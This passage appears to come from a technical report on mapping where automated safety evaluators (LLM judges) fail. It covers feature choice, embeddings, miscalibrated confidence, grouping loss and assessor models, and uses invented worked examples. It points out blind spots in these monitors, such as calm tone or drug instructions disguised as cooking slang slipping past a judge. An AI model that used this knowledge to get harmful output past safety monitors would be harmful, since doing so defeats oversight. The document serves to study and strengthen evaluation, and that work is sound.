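The scoring rule can also make an item difficult. A rule against "inappropriate medical advice" leaves more to interpretation than a rule against stating a dose. To measure vagueness, the laboratory could ask several people to apply each rule to a set of practice responses and record how often two of them disagree. It should not use disagreement about the item itself, because that would require the labels the feature is meant to avoid needing. Vagueness is useless as a feature if the whole suite has one rule, since every item would have the same value. If each harm topic has its own rule, ISA may be unable to distinguish the effect of a vague rule from the effect of the topic.

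People agree on some properties more than others. For Zhang and colleagues' survey, two of the researchers independently labelled 129 collections of prompts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 on format, such as single instructions or conversations, but 0.61 on the kind of thinking the prompts called for. Ratings of specialist knowledge and vagueness will probably be less consistent than topic labels, so a laboratory should have at least two people rate a sample before relying on such ratings.

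### Features from models

Tone and partial compliance depend on what each response means, so labelling them at scale requires a language model. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in automated evaluators, lists 87 attributes of responses, including politeness, confidence, directness and humour. An evaluator may judge the same dangerous advice to be safer in a friendly tone than in a cold one.

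A response partly complies if it gives some of what the user asked for in a harmful request. For example, a model may refuse to write a threatening letter but suggest a few phrases for it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that automated evaluators may be better suited to clear, surface-level signs of danger than to nuanced behaviour. If so, they should do better on outright refusals and full compliance than on the responses in between.

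That pattern would cause a problem for SIFTED. Suppose a laboratory codes refusal as 0, partial compliance as 1 and full compliance as 2, with 100 items of each kind. If the evaluator is wrong on 2 refusals, 40 partial compliances and 2 full compliances, the errors rise and then fall, so their correlation with the code is close to zero. SIFTED would drop the feature even though it accounts for almost all the errors. The laboratory can avoid this by coding partial compliance as 1 and everything else as 0.

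Partial compliance has a more serious weakness, because deciding whether a response partly complies is almost the same task as deciding whether it is harmful. A model that assigns this feature may therefore make the same mistakes as the evaluator. If the evaluator itself assigns the feature, the value also depends on which evaluator is being tested. The same is true if the laboratory uses the evaluator's confidence as a feature.

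### One item as a list of numbers

In an invented test item, a user who takes a prescribed antidepressant asks, over three messages, how to stop taking it. The tested model recommends seeing a doctor but adds a weekly plan for reducing the dose. Its response has 180 words, 12 sentences and 270 syllables, so its reading grade is 0.39 × 15 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 8.0. The scoring rule prohibits "inappropriate medical advice".

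The table shows the item's features. It also gives invented correlations with the evaluator's agreement with experts, from a sample of 400 labelled items.

| Feature | Source | Value | Correlation | First step of SIFTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic is specialised advice | People | 1 | −0.34 | Keep |
| Length in words | Formula | 180 | −0.31 | Keep |
| Language is Korean | Record | 0 | −0.27 | Drop |
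| Number of user turns | Formula | 3 | −0.15 | Drop |
| Reading grade | Formula | 8.0 | −0.06 | Drop |
| Warmth of tone (1–5) | Model | 4 | 0.04 | Drop |
| Partial compliance | Model | 1 | −0.46 | Keep |
| Specialist knowledge (0–2) | People | 2 | −0.38 | Keep |
| Vagueness of the rule | People | 0.25 | −0.22 | Drop |

The item's feature vector is therefore (1, 180, 0, 3, 8.0, 4, 1, 2, 0.25), although a real one would also have columns for the other topics and languages. With 400 items, the correlations for reading grade and tone are too weak to be statistically significant. Those for language, turns and vagueness are significant but weaker than 0.3.

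Four features remain. If specialised advice and specialist knowledge have a correlation of 0.81, and the laboratory asks for three groups, SIFTED will group these two together and leave length and partial compliance in groups of their own. It then tests two combinations, each containing length, partial compliance and either specialised advice or specialist knowledge, and keeps the one that better predicts the evaluator's errors.

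### What SIFTED can miss

Dropping the language feature in this example would be a mistake. Suppose 20 of the 400 items are in Korean. The evaluator is wrong on 10 of them (50%), but on only 38 of the other 380 (10%). Its error rate is five times as high in Korean, yet the correlation is only −0.27 because Korean items are rare. A laboratory should therefore check the error rates of small groups itself. It can add a dropped feature back before running PILOT, or send every Korean item to an expert.

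A small sample causes the opposite problem. With only 40 labelled items, any correlation that is significant at the 5% level is also stronger than 0.3, so SIFTED's second threshold adds no protection. If a laboratory tested all 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* and none were really related to the evaluator's errors, about four would still pass by chance. Starting from a short list of features with a plausible link to errors reduces this risk.

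Correlations with overall agreement can also hide the effect of a feature that increases missed harms but reduces false alarms, as stories did for HarmBench's classifier. The direction of errors also differs between evaluators. A linguist examined the errors of two evaluators for *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember information about users. Among the errors that changed whether an answer counted as correct, 64% of POLLUX's were too strict, while 77% of DeepSeek-R1's were too lenient. It is safer to calculate each feature's correlations separately for the items that experts label harmful and those they label acceptable.

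### Text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Embeddings are quick to compute, taking 5.7 milliseconds per prompt on a graphics processor in Zhang and colleagues' test, and nobody has to decide in advance which properties matter. *Who Judges the Judge?* uses PCA to reduce them to ten numbers per text. It also measures how close each text is to set topics, such as finance and technology. These topic measures are easier to interpret than the ten PCA numbers, which have no obvious meaning.

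Embeddings would be most useful for ISA if items with similar meanings were also similarly difficult. Two studies have tested this for models that answer benchmark questions, but not for the evaluators that score the answers.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) shortened four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following by removing prompts with similar embeddings (*LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*). They measured a prompt's difficulty by how many of 66 models solved it, and paired each removed prompt with the most similar one they had kept. The correlation between the paired prompts' difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across the benchmarks, compared with about zero for random pairs. Even at 0.21, one prompt's difficulty explains only about 4% of the variation in the other's.

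They also found that 58% to 64% of models, depending on the benchmark, got the same result on both prompts, either solving both or failing both. The figures for other pairs with the same category and similar difficulty were within half a percentage point of these. Knowing that two prompts had similar meanings therefore gave almost no information about a model's results beyond what category and difficulty already gave. However, the most similar prompt they kept was not always the most similar one in the benchmark, so near-duplicates may have more in common than these figures suggest.

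Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, compared embeddings with the results of earlier models as features. Their data covered 187 tasks and 32 models, and the 21 oldest models supplied the earlier results. For each task, they sorted the questions into groups, tested a newer model on one central question from each group, and assumed it would do equally well on the rest of that group.

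| Basis for grouping questions | Average error in estimated performance (0–1) | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.210 | 6.7 |
| Earlier models' results | 0.035 | 2.9 |

The error of 0.210 is surprisingly large. Each task used at least 20 questions, and 20 chosen at random would give an average error of about 0.09 at most. Very uneven groups may be partly responsible, because a single question then determines the estimate for many others.

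A safety laboratory can't replace the embeddings on its map with other evaluators' earlier results, because it would already need an item's expert label to know whether those evaluators scored it correctly.

The same weakness could affect evaluators. Two sets of chemical instructions that differ in one quantity would have almost identical embeddings, but experts might label only one of them harmful. Short refusals on unrelated topics could have very different embeddings even though nearly any evaluator would score them correctly. A laboratory can test this on its own data by pairing labelled items with similar embeddings and checking how often the evaluator is right on both or wrong on both.

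Embeddings are better at identifying topics. In the three benchmarks with category labels, Kjorvezir and colleagues found that 59% to 95% of their similar pairs shared a category, compared with 8% to 37% of random pairs. A laboratory could use embeddings to suggest harm topics for unlabelled items or to find kinds of prompt that its experts have not yet labelled.

### Signs of a missing feature

If a laboratory leaves out an important feature, the evaluator's correct and incorrect scores will stay mixed in one part of the plane. For example, if the invented evaluator that does badly on stories is mapped using only length and topic, a story and a direct reply with the same length and topic have the same position, so no boundary on the map can separate them.

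In one quarter of Neelofar and colleagues' map, random testing and a simple genetic algorithm did well on some Java classes and badly on others, and the nine features did not explain why. Low accuracy in PYTHIA's classifiers is another warning sign that features may be missing. In the timetabling study, accuracy was 81% for simulated annealing and 77% for tabu search, which led Smith-Miles and Muñoz to suggest that both algorithms, especially tabu search, might need more features.

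Scores can also be mixed for other reasons. The experts may have made mistakes, the evaluator may give different verdicts on different runs, or the projection onto two coordinates may have lost information from the features. To find the cause, a laboratory can rerun the evaluator on some of the items and have experts relabel them. It can also train a classifier on all the features instead of the two coordinates. If that classifier separates the correct scores from the incorrect ones, the features are adequate and the projection caused the mixing.

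If none of these explains the mixture, someone should read pairs of neighbouring items, one scored correctly and one incorrectly, and look for a difference. In the invented example, a reader would soon notice the stories. The laboratory can then add the new feature and rebuild the map. Smith-Miles and Muñoz think a new feature is likely to be valuable if it makes the classifiers more accurate. As with ReliableBench's choice of behaviours, the laboratory should measure the improvement on labelled items that it did not use to devise the feature.

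## What happens when the features depend on the evaluator itself?

An automated evaluator's confidence in each verdict is an obvious candidate for an ISA feature because obtaining it takes almost no extra computation. Confidence is an evaluator-dependent feature, since its value comes from the evaluator under test, whereas a response's word count is the same whichever evaluator the laboratory uses. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) uses the term "intrinsic" for features like word count, which describe only the item.

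Several features that a laboratory might consider depend on the evaluator:

| Feature | How it depends on the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Verdict or stated confidence | The evaluator produces it directly |
| Token probabilities or internal embeddings | They come from the evaluator's own calculations |
| Topic or difficulty tags from the evaluator | One misreading can spoil both the tag and the verdict |
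| Disagreement with other evaluators | It can change when any member of the group changes |
| Tags from a related model | The related model may make the same mistakes as the evaluator |

### How much these features reveal about errors

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested stated confidence with 500 imaginary three-sided dice. The evaluator, gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Some descriptions gave no information about the odds and others gave a great deal. Because Lail had set the odds, the error in each prediction could be calculated exactly, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap:

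| Information in the description | Average error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The evaluator gave its highest confidence scores when it had no information, and low scores when its predictions were almost perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a rank correlation of 0.22). Perhaps the scores reflected confidence that equal odds were the best guess without information, rather than confidence that the guess was accurate. Even so, a laboratory that treated them as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

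Safety classifiers can also be confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often they make errors with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in its comparison, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. Earlier research cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety classifiers are overconfident, especially on jailbreaks and on responses from different models.

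Token probabilities are the likelihoods a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these probabilities predict an evaluator's errors on JudgeBench, where the evaluator has to pick the correct answer from each pair. Across seven evaluators, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so even the best result was not far above chance (0.5).

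An evaluator's internal embeddings, the numbers it computes while processing an item, may contain more information, but they have no fixed meaning outside that model. Embeddings from a separate model that the laboratory keeps unchanged don't have this problem, because they stay the same when the evaluator changes.

Tags are easier to understand, but the evaluator may get the tag and the verdict wrong for the same reason. Suppose a response uses cooking slang to explain how to make an illegal drug. An evaluator that misses the slang will tag the topic as cooking and pass the response. On the map, this missed harm will appear among real recipes, which the evaluator scores almost perfectly.

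Another weakness of difficulty tags is that models can be poor judges of difficulty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions and compared the ratings with real students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28, and only 0.13 for medical licensing questions. The models' ratings agreed with one another more than with the students' results. The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes hardly better than chance, so an evaluator may also struggle to recognise items that are hard to score.

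Disagreement uses information from several evaluators, but less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine evaluators from seven model families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of evaluators and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine evaluators and an average correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9/4.13, or about 2.18. The evaluators were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Independent evaluators of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. A disagreement score of zero can therefore still hide errors, as it did for the safety evaluators that were unanimous but wrong.

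The same correlations matter if a laboratory uses one model to tag items and another to score them. In Kohli's study, the correlation between two evaluators' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula above, a pair is equivalent to 1.72 independent votes at the low end of that range and only 1.25 at the high end. The average correlation across seven families was 0.39, so choosing a tagging model from a different company does not make its errors independent of the scoring model's.

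### Confident errors beside confident successes

The main argument against evaluator-dependent features is that they make the map circular. The laboratory wants to know when it can trust the evaluator, but each item's position would depend on the evaluator's output. In the extreme case where the verdict is the only feature, all passed responses share one position and all flagged responses share another, so the map shows only how often passes and flags are right overall.

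As long as experts supply the labels, the analysis is only partly circular, because their labels can still expose the evaluator's errors. It would become fully circular if the laboratory replaced those labels with verdicts from the evaluator or a closely related model. The reference labels would then repeat the evaluator's mistakes, making the evaluator's footprints look purer than they are.

Even with independent expert labels, confidence can hide an important difference between items. Suppose that an evaluator passes 1,000 responses, each with 93% confidence. Most are plainly worded, but 100 give their advice in a calm, reassuring tone, which the evaluator tends to mistake for safety:

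| Wording | Responses | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Calm | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 69 | 6.9% |

The evaluator is right on 93.1% of the responses, so its confidence looks excellent overall, but neither group has an error rate close to 6.9%. A map that uses only confidence puts all 1,000 responses at the same position, so it can't separate the 69 errors from the 931 correct verdicts.

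Suppose half of the next tested model's responses are calmly worded. Among 1,000 new responses, the evaluator makes 5 errors on the 500 plain ones and 300 on the 500 calm ones, so its error rate rises to 30.5%. Its confidence is still 93% on every response, and the map looks the same. A laboratory that had chosen a confidence threshold to keep the error rate below 7% would now be accepting more than four times that rate.

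A separately measured tone feature separates the plain responses from the calm ones. If the laboratory accepts the plain responses and sends the calm ones to experts, 9 errors remain in the first set and 5 in the second. The change in the mix is now visible in the workload, because the second set needs 500 expert reviews instead of 100. SIFTED would keep the tone feature, because its correlation with the errors in the first set is about 0.70. Confidence never varies, so it has no correlation with them.

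Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, explain the general problem. They give the example of patients whom a cancer test assigns a 60% risk. The figure can be right for the group as a whole even if everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another does. They divide the error in a set of probabilities into three parts:

- Calibration loss is the error that arises when the stated probability differs from the average result for items with that probability.
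- Grouping loss is the error that arises when items with the same stated probability have different true risks.
- Irreducible loss is the uncertainty that would remain even if every item's true risk were known.

For the invented responses, squared error gives these values, if tone is the only thing that affects the risk of an error:

| Type of loss | 900 plain, 100 calm | 500 plain, 500 calm |
|---|---|---|
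| Calibration | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Grouping | 0.031 | 0.087 |
| Irreducible | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.064 | 0.267 |

In the first set, calibration loss is practically zero, but grouping loss accounts for almost half of the total. A laboratory that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong until the mix changed, after it had begun to rely on the confidence scores. In real data, splitting items by tone would give only a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the calm group could contain subgroups with different risks.

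Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing image and language models, especially on data unlike their training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence in their answers. One source of variation was the popularity of the question's subject.

There is also evidence that tone affects safety evaluators. As well as testing apologies, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a friendly closing line to responses, offering further help. The line did not affect safety, but it raised the response's net win rate by 10 points with Claude 3 Haiku as the evaluator and lowered it by 17 points with Claude 3 Sonnet. A tone feature might therefore help explain both evaluators' errors, even though the effect goes in opposite directions.

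The method of collecting responses can also change the mix. Best-of-N, a prompting method in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, produces many responses to a prompt and keeps the one that an evaluator rates most likely to be harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses an evaluator's scores to guide its search for prompts. Both can therefore collect harmless responses that the evaluator confidently flags as harmful. If the evaluator under test makes the same mistakes, more of its confident flags will be wrong.

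### Moving items and unclear boundaries

Evaluator-dependent features cause another problem when a laboratory compares evaluators. Each item has one row in the ISA table, shared by all the evaluators, but two evaluators can differ in their confidence about it. Suppose confidence has a weight of 0.6 in z₁, one of the map's two coordinates. If one evaluator's confidence is a standard deviation above average and the other's is a standard deviation below, the item's two positions will be 1.2 units apart on z₁.

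The laboratory could draw a separate map for each evaluator, but the footprints would no longer be comparable. A footprint that covers 40% of one map may contain different items from a footprint that covers 40% of another. Averaging the two confidence scores would give each item one position, but it would hide which evaluator had low confidence. The laboratory could also put each evaluator's confidence in its own column. It would then have to run both evaluators on every new item before placing it on the map, and it would have to rebuild the map to add a third evaluator's confidence.

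Updating the evaluator can move the items even if the laboratory uses only one evaluator. Suppose that the average confidence is 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a new version reports confidence 8 points higher on every item. If the laboratory keeps the old scaling, and leaving aside PRELIM's Box-Cox transformation, each item moves by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 units along z₁. Some items will cross the border of a trusted region, although neither their text nor the evaluator's verdicts have changed.

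Rescaling the new scores would cancel a uniform increase like this one. It would not help if the new version became more confident only about calm responses, because their scores would move relative to the rest. A change to the evaluator's prompt could cause the same uneven shift. Internal embeddings are even less stable, since a retrained model can represent the same text with entirely different numbers.

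The boundary that CLOISTER draws also becomes harder to interpret. If the features are length and language, an empty area might mean that the laboratory has no long responses in Korean and can collect some. If one feature is confidence, an empty area might only mean that this evaluator never reports low confidence on long Korean responses, in which case collecting more of them would not fill it.

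The theoretical limits of 0 and 100 don't solve this, because an evaluator may use only part of the scale. In a second experiment, Lail asked the evaluator to predict how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs. Its average confidence was above 90, even though its predictions missed the people's answers by about three times what sampling error could explain. A boundary drawn from those confidence scores would reflect how this evaluator assigns confidence more than the range of possible items, and ordinary items might fall outside it when the evaluator's next version scores them.

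### Why ISA already uses algorithms' results as features

Algorithm selection researchers often use one algorithm's results to predict another's. *Characterizing classification datasets* (2018) calls this landmarking, which means describing a dataset by how well fast, simple algorithms perform on it. According to *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025), good landmarking algorithms run quickly and have different biases. If two perform alike on every dataset, only one is needed. *Ensemble Learning Based Classification Algorithm Recommendation* (2021) also recommends algorithms that learn in different ways.

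Smith-Miles and Muñoz used landmarking in the timetabling study, where the graph-colouring algorithm DSATUR supplied one of the seven features on the final map. Because DSATUR was not being tested, each timetable had the same value for this feature under both timetabling algorithms, and changing either algorithm would not have changed that value.

Some researchers derive features from the results of the algorithms under test. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) has a section on features taken from an algorithm's own run. Renau and Hart (2024), in *On the Utility of Probing Trajectories for Algorithm-Selection*, argue that features of the problem alone can be misleading, because similar-looking problems are not always similarly difficult for a particular algorithm.

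Renau and Hart tested this with three optimisation algorithms and 24 mathematical functions. They ran each algorithm briefly and used its progress to predict which of the three would eventually do best. With up to 280 evaluations of a function, predictions based on the progress of one algorithm, particle swarm optimisation, had a median accuracy of 100%. Predictions based on conventional features of the functions had a median accuracy of 90% with 300 evaluations and 90.8% with 500. But the training data included other versions of every test function, such as rotated or shifted ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on new functions.

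Confidence differs from these features because they measure results that can be checked. The function being optimised determines how good each of an algorithm's early attempts is, and anyone can check DSATUR's colouring. An evaluator's brief first look at a response would produce only another opinion. The closest equivalent to early progress would be whether that opinion was correct, which nobody knows without an expert label.

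A laboratory can still borrow the idea of landmarking by running a simple, fixed evaluator on every item and using its verdict as a feature. The simple evaluator could be a keyword search for refusals or a small safety classifier. Its verdicts don't have to be right. For example, if a strong evaluator often fails on responses that contain refusal phrases but also give instructions, a keyword search could help locate those responses.

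Rice's requirement that features take little computation also matters less here. A safety laboratory wants to avoid the expense of expert review, but it will usually run its evaluator on every response anyway. The evaluator's confidence is therefore available by the time the laboratory decides whether to ask an expert.

Confidence can also become a much better predictor if the laboratory checks it against independent expert labels. Radharapu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple model that estimates the chance of a correct verdict from the evaluator's internal embeddings, using verdicts whose correctness they knew. For Llama 70B, the results compare with stated confidence as follows. The first three rows give the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better:

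| Measure | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on new items from the training benchmark | 0.131 | 0.025 |
| Gap on JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| Gap on RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| AUROC on JudgeBench | 0.580 | 0.581 |

The probe halved the gap on JudgeBench, a benchmark it had not been trained on, but did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, where the evaluators were more accurate. On JudgeBench, the probe made Llama's confidence more realistic on average, but its AUROC shows that it separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones no better than before. Better calibration alone would therefore not separate Llama's errors from its successes on an ISA map. The method also requires access to the evaluator's internal embeddings, and the laboratory may have to retrain the probe whenever the evaluator changes.

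An evaluator's confidence can be useful even when it is badly wrong, as long as it is wrong in a consistent way. Lail simulated a laboratory that used features supplied by the evaluator to decide which 10% of items to send to experts. Using these features achieved a larger share of the best possible reduction in error than using a standard measure of uncertainty, by about 50 percentage points. The advantage was about the same when high confidence meant a high risk of error, because the method learned from the labels to reverse the scale. When confidence carried no information, the advantage fell to 3.6 points. Adding a moderately good signal that did not come from the evaluator raised it to 23.5 points.

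Features leak when they contain information from the expert labels that the laboratory wants to predict. A column recording whether the evaluator agreed with the expert would leak, and a measure of difficulty computed from the labels could too. A feature can depend on the evaluator without leaking. The evaluator's confidence, for example, does not leak, because the evaluator produces it without access to the expert's answer.

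*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) applies the same distinction to choosing which evaluators to run on each item. The choice can depend on another classifier's output or on disagreement between evaluators that have already run, but not on human labels. On JailbreakBench, a test of responses to adversarial prompts, this approach was right on 85.3% of items using an average of 2.3 evaluators per item, compared with 83.5% for the best single evaluator. Signals from other models can therefore help, although the gain in this test was small.

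### How to use these features more safely

The simplest precaution is to build the map from features that don't depend on the evaluator, and consider the evaluator's confidence separately afterwards. In the example with calm responses, the laboratory would place the items by tone, topic and length, then compare high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts within each region. It would accept a verdict only if the item lay in a trusted region and the evaluator's confidence was high enough for that region.

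The laboratory has to remove confidence from the table before running SIFTED. If the evaluator is usually more confident about calm responses, SIFTED may put tone and confidence in the same group and keep only confidence. The laboratory should also check any correction to the confidence scores separately in each region. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier work on evaluators' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

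Features that a program calculates directly from the text are the easiest to keep independent of the evaluator. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) uses such features because they take little computation, give the same result every time and require no language model. But a formula may not detect a reassuring tone, and the second layer can't help if the map lacks the feature that separates the errors. Each extra layer also leaves fewer expert labels in each group. With 600 labelled items, ten regions and three levels of confidence, each combination has an average of only 20 labels.

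One way to look for a missing feature is to search the confident verdicts for groups with unusually high error rates. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* does this with a decision tree, which splits the data by one property at a time. The tree can find groups that nobody defined in advance, but it can only use properties that the laboratory has already recorded. A person who reads the confident errors may notice properties that were not recorded.

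People can tag the features that require judgement, such as tone. They don't have to be safety experts, but they should not see the evaluator's verdict, because it might influence them. Labour limits this approach, since somebody has to read and tag each new response before it has a position.

A language model can assign tags much faster, and its tags can be useful if the instructions are specific. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides detailed scales for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. GPT-4o's ratings predicted which questions other models would answer correctly, and did so better than text embeddings on new tasks.

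This result is much better than what Li and colleagues found for difficulty ratings. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues asked for direct estimates of a question's difficulty, while Zhou and colleagues defined each level of each scale with examples and then learned from models' results how the levels affected success. A laboratory should therefore ask a tagging model whether a response contains reassurance, for example, rather than whether an evaluator would find the response difficult.

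The tagging model's mistakes can still undo the benefit if they coincide with the evaluator's. Suppose that a model tags the first 1,000 responses in the example and mistakes 30 of the 100 calm ones for plain ones. Its tags are 97% accurate in both of these cases:

| Which calm responses it mistakes for plain | Errors among "plain" responses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mixture, with the evaluator wrong on 18 of the 30 | 27 of 930 | 2.9% |
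| Only ones on which the evaluator is also wrong | 39 of 930 | 4.2% |

With perfect tags, the error rate would be 1%. The tagging model's overall accuracy can't show which case applies. The laboratory has to have people check a sample of tags, and compare the tagging model's accuracy on items the evaluator scored correctly with its accuracy on items the evaluator got wrong. If the tags are much less accurate on the items the evaluator got wrong, the two models probably share a weakness, even if they have different names or makers.

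To keep items from moving on the map, the laboratory should record the exact model, prompt and settings behind every feature, and use the same ones for each new item. Freezing the tagging model separately from the evaluator is especially useful, because updating the evaluator then changes the verdicts but not the map. This is easiest with an open-weight model that the laboratory can store, since a company may withdraw a proprietary one. But a frozen model's tags may be less accurate on text written by newer models.

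The laboratory can find out whether a dependent feature is worth including by comparing predictions with and without it. Zhu and colleagues use a suitable measure to decide whether an additional evaluator is useful. Adapted to features, it is

gain = average of (e − p₁)² − average of (e − p₂)²

where e is 1 if the evaluator made an error on the item and 0 if it didn't, p₁ is the predicted chance of an error without the extra feature, and p₂ is the prediction with it. In the first set of 1,000 responses, adding tone to a prediction based on confidence gives a gain of 0.064 − 0.033 = 0.031, which is the grouping loss from the earlier table. Zhu and colleagues usually required a gain of at least 0.005. Adding confidence to a prediction based on tone gives a gain of zero, because confidence is the same for every response.

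For a fair comparison, the laboratory needs one set of labelled items to train the prediction model, another to choose the features and a third to measure the final result. More signals don't always help. When Zhu and colleagues tested evaluators of text summaries, the squared error was 0.060 with all seven signals combined, compared with 0.045 for the best signal alone.

This test is limited because held-out items usually come from the same source as the training items. In a random sample of the first 1,000 responses, the error rate at 93% confidence would appear stable at about 7%. The laboratory should therefore also test the predictions on responses from a different model or prompting method. In the second set, the error rate predicted from confidence would be 6.9%, but the true rate would be 30.5%. The predictions for plain and calm responses would still be right.

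Finally, the laboratory can repeat the analysis with a different evaluator, recalculating the features that depend on it. If a region of frequent errors disappears, it probably reflected a peculiarity of the first evaluator's confidence. If the region remains, the items themselves may be difficult. Two evaluators with correlated errors could produce the same misleading region, so the comparison is more informative when the correlation between their errors is low.

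Before adopting an updated evaluator, the laboratory should also run it on a fixed set of items with expert labels, and count how many verdicts change and how many items move into or out of a trusted region. Pacchiardi and colleagues combined a new model's results on a small reference set with earlier models' results to predict which other questions the new model would answer correctly. On questions like those in the training data, these predictions were about as good as predictions that required testing the new model on far more questions. On unfamiliar kinds of question, all the methods they tried became much less accurate. An updated evaluator that does well on the old reference items may therefore still fail on a new kind of response, and the laboratory will need new expert labels to find out.

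## Can an evaluator's errors be predicted item by item?

A footprint describes items that experts have already labelled. It saves expert time only if the features it is based on also predict the evaluator's errors on unlabelled items. Most research on such predictions concerns language models that answer questions. Two studies have examined evaluators directly, but neither deals with safety.

### Assessor models

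An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a particular item. Pacchiardi and colleagues, whose method of testing new models on a small reference set is one version of the idea, also describe the simplest case, an assessor for a single language model. The researcher runs the language model on a set of prompts and records zᵢ = 1 if its answer to prompt pᵢ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A classifier h then learns to predict these results from the prompt's features f(pᵢ) by minimising

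Σ ℓ(h(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for inaccurate predictions. For a new prompt p, h(f(p)) is the estimated chance of a correct answer.

This kind of assessor doesn't need the language model's answer, so a developer can use it before running the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe earlier research in which a small assessor could reject almost half of a larger model's failures in advance. How useful that is depends on how many correct answers the assessor would also reject. For an assessor of a safety evaluator, zᵢ would be 1 when the evaluator agrees with the expert label. The assessor's features could describe the response and the scoring rule as well as the prompt, because the response already exists when the evaluator runs.

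Pacchiardi and colleagues tested assessors on 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets and on 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a general benchmark. More often than not, text embeddings predicted success better than word frequencies or averaged word vectors. Assessors lost accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question, such as arithmetic or law, even when they had learned from the same language model's results on thousands of other questions, so the embeddings had not captured a general pattern of success. Detailed demand ratings like those of Zhou and colleagues may do better.

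Features that are easy to interpret can also correlate with failure. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) described 369,837 real queries by 17 linguistic features and compared these with how often language models hallucinated. Models hallucinated more often on queries with deeply nested clauses or missing details, and less often on answerable questions with a clear purpose. The effect of a specialised subject varied between datasets and models, so if one evaluator often makes errors on a harm topic, another may not.

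*Clotho Measuring Task Specific Pre Generation Test Adequacy for LLM Inputs* estimates how difficult an input is from the model's internal state before the model produces any output, and uses the estimates to choose inputs for people to label. If this method were applied to an evaluator, the estimates would depend on that evaluator, so they would be better suited to choosing items for experts to label than to serving as axes of a map shared across evaluators.

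### Reliability models for ten evaluators

The closest existing experiment to an ISA map of evaluators is LLM Jury-on-Demand, which a Wells Fargo team describes in *Who Judges the Judge?*. For each item, the system predicts which of ten evaluators are most likely to match the human score and combines their scores. The ten are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4-reasoning, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1.

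The evaluators scored summaries and retrieval-based answers, which a language model writes from documents that a search has found. They scored both for completeness, relevance and groundedness, which means that the source supports what the text says. (For the relevance of retrieval-based answers, they scored the retrieved documents instead.) The system works in four steps:

1. It rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1 and labels an evaluator's score "good" if it is within a set tolerance of the human score.
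2. It computes the features of the source and of the output separately. Besides length, readability and embeddings, these include the ratio of the output's length to the source's and the number of sentences with a negation.
3. It trains a separate model for each evaluator, task and quality to predict the "good" label. The models use XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Their output is a reliability r between 0 and 1.
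4. For a new item, it selects the K evaluators with the highest reliabilities and averages their scores, giving evaluator i the weight rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_K).

Suppose K is 3, and the selected evaluators have reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If they give a summary 5, 4 and 2 points, its final score is 2.0 + 1.4 + 0.5 = 3.9.

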